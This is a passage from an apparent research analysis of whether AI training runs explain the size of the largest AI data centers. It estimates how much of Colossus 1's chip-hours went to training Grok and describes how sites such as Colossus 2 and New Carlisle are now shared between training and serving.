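This comparison probably makes training look too small, because the database can include only runs whose power Epoch AI can estimate. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of any run at New Carlisle, and a run using most of that site would make training look larger. Poleg's chart also shows average power draw during a run, which is lower than the capacity the run needs.

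The largest sites have also grown faster than the largest known training runs. The IT power of the largest known run rose from about 139 MW for Grok 3 to about 209 MW for Astra, or about 1.3-fold a year between their releases, while the size of the largest site grew about 2.3-fold a year. The largest sites and runs were about the same size in 2024, but the sites are now larger.

### How much of Colossus 1 went to Grok

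A training run can use all of a site's chips for a few months and still account for less than half of the site's computing over a longer period. Only one large site, Colossus 1, allows a rough calculation of this share.

The site had 100,000 H100s for the 168 days from September 2, 2024 to February 17, 2025, or about 403 million H100-hours. It then had 200,000 for the 133 days to the end of June 2025, or about 638 million. The total is about 1,040 million H100-hours in the ten months before xAI released Grok 4.

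Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, about 24 percent of the site's capacity. Grok 3 probably took up to 288 million, if 100,000 GPUs ran for 120 days. The two figures may overlap, because Epoch AI scaled up its Grok 4 estimate from what it knew about Grok 3. Together, the two models took about a quarter of the site's capacity if the figures overlap almost completely, or about half if they don't overlap at all.

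Either share is far above OpenAI's in 2024, when final training runs took about 7 percent of the company's computing. A high share is to be expected for xAI, which had few users and had built the site quickly for one purpose. Even so, at least half of the site's chip-hours went to experiments, serving Grok's users or smaller jobs, or went unused.

### What the sites do now

xAI built Colossus 1 to train Grok, but the site now mainly helps a competitor serve its customers. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's computing capacity, more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Anthropic said the capacity would directly benefit Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. The same day, it doubled the amount of work that paying users could do with Claude Code in a five-hour period and stopped lowering the limit during busy hours on two of its plans.

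In a post quoted by Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Musk wrote that he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because "SpaceXAI had already moved training to Colossus 2". That makes sense, because developers want the newest and largest cluster for their biggest runs. Once a larger one opens, the old one is still good for serving, which doesn't need so many chips on one network. xAI used Colossus 1 itself for about 21 months. If Anthropic keeps it for serving for two years, the site will have served Claude's users for longer than it trained Grok.

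Using the Memphis chips to serve subscribers can free up chips elsewhere for training, so the lease may also have increased Anthropic's capacity for research. According to Forlini, Anthropic has software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies. With such a system, a site's main use could change from one week to the next, and its owner might not know what its tenant was running.

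Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Anthropic started using the site in June 2026. How the three divide it isn't public, so the seven training jobs could have used most of it or only a small part.

Anthropic is New Carlisle's only user, but it uses the site for at least two jobs. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips across three states. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) quotes the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in the same month that about 500,000 of the chips were in Indiana. About half of the chips were therefore at other sites, which would have made little sense if Anthropic had needed them all on one local network.

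Amazon also opened New Carlisle in stages. Seven buildings were running in June 2025, eleven in December, sixteen in March 2026 and eighteen in October, each with about 57 MW of IT power. Anthropic could use each group as soon as it was ready. A project that depended on one enormous training run would have gained much less from the early buildings.

Outsiders know who uses Abilene and the two Fairwater sites, but not how much of the work there is training. OpenAI's roughly even split between research and serving in 2025 is an average over all its sites, so the company could have concentrated training at the largest ones.

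### Whether serving alone has produced a gigawatt site

None of the five largest sites is known to have been built mainly for serving. This is the best remaining argument that training explains their size, because if serving alone favored such large sites, at least one of the five would probably be a serving site.

Google owned more AI computing than any other company at the end of 2025 and has one of the largest audiences for its models. In Epoch AI's data from June 2026, its 13 operating AI sites had a combined 1.6 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as much as any company's largest site. But no Google site had more than about 310,000. Epoch AI generally counts buildings more than 10 km apart as separate sites, which might hide a larger cluster, but Google's neighboring sites in Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs together had only about 310,000.

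A company can evidently serve an enormous number of users from medium-sized sites. But Google's record counts equally against the training explanation, because it trained its Gemini models on the same kind of sites by linking several data centers. Google may also be moving to larger sites, since Epoch AI expects one called Goodnight to reach 2 million H100-equivalents in late 2027.

Colossus 1 is the largest site known to be used mostly for serving. At 340 MW of IT power, it has about a third of New Carlisle's capacity, and xAI sized it for training. Some customers' needs also favor serving from smaller, scattered sites. Anthropic's customers in finance, health care and government increasingly need their data to stay in their own region, so the company is adding inference capacity in Asia and Europe.

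The comparison is limited because owners seldom announce what share of a site they intend for serving, and Meta hasn't had to say how it will use Prometheus. A site that does both training and serving can also be large because it needs capacity for both.

### How far the claim holds

Training is the most convincing explanation for the size of the first large clusters. xAI called Colossus 1 a training system, had few Grok users and used all of the site's first 100,000 chips for one run. Less is known about other early clusters, but OpenAI also used about 25,000 linked chips to train GPT-4 when it was only beginning to sell chatbots. Demand for serving models was too small to explain sites of that size.

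Training only partly explains the size of today's largest sites. It accounts for the fast networks, the preference for one location and probably the first 200 to 400 MW, which is enough for any run whose size is known. It doesn't account for the rest unless developers are already doing much larger runs in secret or are building for runs they haven't started. Building for future runs is plausible because a site's size reflects what its owner expected years earlier. Amazon, for example, began clearing land at New Carlisle in February 2024, more than two and a half years before the site passed a gigawatt. EPRI's forecast of 1 to 2 GW for the largest run in 2028 is also close to the size of the sites planned for that year. But developers would have much the same plans if they expected to need more of every kind of computing.

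Whether training uses most of the energy at these sites depends on whether "training" means all research computing or only the final training runs, which people usually have in mind. Suppose a site divides its capacity evenly between research and serving users, as OpenAI did overall in 2025. If servers doing research average 70 percent of their rated power and those serving users average 32 to 56 percent, research takes 56 to 69 percent of the servers' energy. Final training runs made up about 10 to 23 percent of research spending at the three developers with published estimates, so they would take only about 6 to 16 percent of the servers' energy. At a site like Colossus 1 since June 2026, even research as a whole probably doesn't use most of the energy.
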